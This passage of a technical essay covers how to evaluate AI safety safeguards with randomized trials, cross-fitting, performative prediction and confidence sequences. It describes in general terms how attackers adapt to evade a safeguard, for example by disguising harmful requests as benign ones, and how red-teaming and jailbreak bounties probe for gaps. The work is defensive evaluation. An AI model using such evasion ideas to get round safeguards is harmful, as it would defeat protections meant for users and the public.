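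Unlike in a randomized trial, every model in the study answered every prompt, so the researchers could compare all the answers directly without randomization. But the study had no users, so the results can't show what people did with an answer, whether they tried again, or how much a safeguard's false positives harmed them. The study also can't show how often live traffic changes as abruptly as it does when an entire category is new.

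Its warning about hindsight does apply here. Suppose a provider compares its router with whichever of "always guard" and "never guard" scored better in the trial. If both rules have a true value of 0.85 and each is tested on 1,000 requests, the higher score will be about 0.006 too high on average. The provider can avoid this bias by naming the comparison rule in advance or choosing it on the training folds.

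### Folds split by time or category

Ordinary cross-fitting divides requests into folds at random, so each router's training and test data have the same mixture of months and topics. The result estimates how well the learning procedure will do on future traffic that resembles past traffic. A provider worried about new topics can instead hold out one topic at a time, and one worried about drift can train on earlier months and test on later ones.

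These splits provide a harder test, but some of Li and Imai's results no longer apply, because they require random splitting as well as random assignment and random sampling. Treatment is still randomly assigned within each fold, so if the provider trains a router on four categories and tests it on the fifth, the estimate is unbiased for that router's average outcome on those particular test requests. But the routers are no longer trained and tested on the same population, so the average over folds has no guaranteed relation to the value on future traffic.

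The variance formula fails as well, because it assumes that all folds have the same expected result. In the example of policy f, there are five folds of 400 requests, and each fold's estimate has a variance of 0.000343. If the policy's true value also varies between categories with a standard deviation of 0.03, the variance between the fold estimates averages about 0.00124. The formula subtracts four-fifths of this from 0.000343 and gives a negative variance, −0.00065. With Imai and Li's limit, the standard error is 0.0083, which accounts for noise within these five categories but not for how a sixth category might differ. If the five were a random draw from many categories, the standard error would be about 0.016.

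New categories of misuse probably don't arrive as random draws. Bhatti and Vaddina note that their own bounds assume the categories arise independently, and that splitting the data by category doesn't make this true. Their results also depended on which categories shared a fold. Over 200 random groupings, the advantage of hindsight with two models was mostly between 0.026 and 0.045.

When the data are split by time, standard cross-fitting would train on March to test on February, but no provider can train on future data in practice. A realistic version trains on January and tests on February, then trains on both months and tests on March. The routers then have different amounts of training data, and January never serves as test data.

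Random folds are still reasonable when traffic changes slowly. Reporting the category split as well is useful because a large gap between the two results suggests that the router relies on having seen similar requests.

### Policies that change their own traffic

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they are later used on. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(f) denotes the traffic that arrives once policy f is in general use. The provider wants to know the value of f on D(f), but a trial that runs while g is still the main rule measures the value of f on D(g).

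A short trial can therefore overstate lasting protection. Policy f gains 0.040 when attackers are unprepared. If half of them later learn to word their requests so that f doesn't flag them, the gain falls to 0.10 × ½ × 0.50 − 0.010 = 0.015. If four-fifths of them learn, the gain is zero. A longer trial may not reveal this decline, because when only 1% of accounts have the new policy, most attackers never encounter it and keep adapting to the old one.

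The usual response is to retrain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged, if the loss function (the measure of error that training minimizes) is well behaved and a small change in the model changes the data only a little. Otherwise it may never settle. Even a stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because retraining fits the current data and doesn't account for how the next model will change them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that even if a provider keeps retraining, the model in use is no longer optimal while each new version is being prepared.

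The proof also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is doubtful for attackers, who remember what worked. A small change to a threshold could also redirect many of them at once if they share their methods.

Adaptation can also make an experiment understate the benefit, because some attackers may give up. Suppose the provider has launched f and withholds it from a small random share of flagged requests. If half of the attackers have found a way around f, the experiment measures a gain of about 0.015. If half have left instead, it measures about the same gain, because they are missing from both arms. But if those who left do no more harm than those who get guarded answers, the true gain over having no safeguard is still 0.040 per original request. Human review of a random sample of unflagged requests would help distinguish the two cases, but it wouldn't show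 whether the missing attackers had moved to another provider.

### Average harm and the worst case

A trial weights each kind of request by how often people send it, so a gap in the safeguard that almost nobody has found barely affects the average. But an attacker who knows about the gap can use it every time and may tell others.

Policy f scores 0.030 higher than g on ordinary traffic because it leaves most risky-looking benign requests alone. An attacker who notices this can disguise a harmful request as one of them, so f may do worse than g against attackers despite its higher average score.

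Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat a safeguard, addresses that threat. A single success proves that the safeguard has a gap, which an average from a trial can't rule out. A failure is harder to interpret because it depends on the team's skill and how long the team tried. Red-teamers choose requests that might work, so their success rate doesn't estimate the rate of harm in ordinary traffic. It also doesn't measure how much help other users lose because of the safeguard.

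Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Its draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. The rating doesn't depend on how often the jailbreak has appeared in traffic. A provider could require every candidate policy to pass red-teaming and then use a randomized trial to choose among those that pass.

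### Monitoring after launch

A provider can keep measuring after launch by permanently withholding the safeguard from a small random share of flagged requests within the safety margin. The provider needs about 220 unguarded requests in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting that policy f's gain has halved between them. This can reveal a broad decline in usefulness, but detecting a change in rare, serious harm would take far more data.

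After each update to the classifier or either model, the provider should start a new estimate instead of adding to the old one. Frequent updates leave little data for each version, so checks that need less new data are useful in the meantime. Shire and Kim rescored a stored set of benign prompts and reset the threshold, which returned the share of benign prompts flagged to its target without any new labels. This doesn't show whether the classifier still catches harmful requests. It also requires a clean stored set. When they deliberately contaminated 1% of the set with certain harmful prompts, the reset classifier flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

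Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of error. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look. If the provider checks a growing dataset ten times at equal intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks. Anytime-valid intervals, also called confidence sequences, keep the chance of ever missing the true value below 5%, however often the provider checks.

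*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) develops several kinds of confidence sequence, including some that shrink almost as fast as ordinary confidence intervals as data accumulate. Confidence sequences are wider, though. The normal mixture, a common construction, gives an interval about 55% wider than an ordinary one even at the sample size for which it is tuned, so it needs about 2.4 times as many requests to match the ordinary interval's width.

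Some of these methods also avoid the random-sampling assumption. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) argue that a single fixed population is hard to justify when users arrive over time and products keep changing. Their results, like Neyman's original ones, rely only on random assignment. Their intervals cover the total difference in outcomes to date between treating everyone who has entered the experiment and treating no one. An outcome that hasn't happened yet counts as zero, so the estimate can change as delayed harm appears. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) takes a similar approach to experiments that follow the same units over time.

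These intervals remain valid when traffic changes because they apply only to traffic already seen. Lindon and Kallus say the intervals are meant to report what is known so far, and that declaring one arm better for the future would require strong assumptions about how conditions will change. The intervals still require no interference between units, so retries remain a problem.

A running average can also hide a recent failure. If policy f gains 0.040 for nine months and nothing in the tenth, the average with months weighted equally is still 0.036. Shorter windows would reveal the drop sooner, but they contain fewer requests, so their confidence intervals are wider. Alarms based only on the classifier's scores react faster, but harmless changes can trigger them. Leong found that one such test gave 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless it was recalibrated on representative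 traffic.
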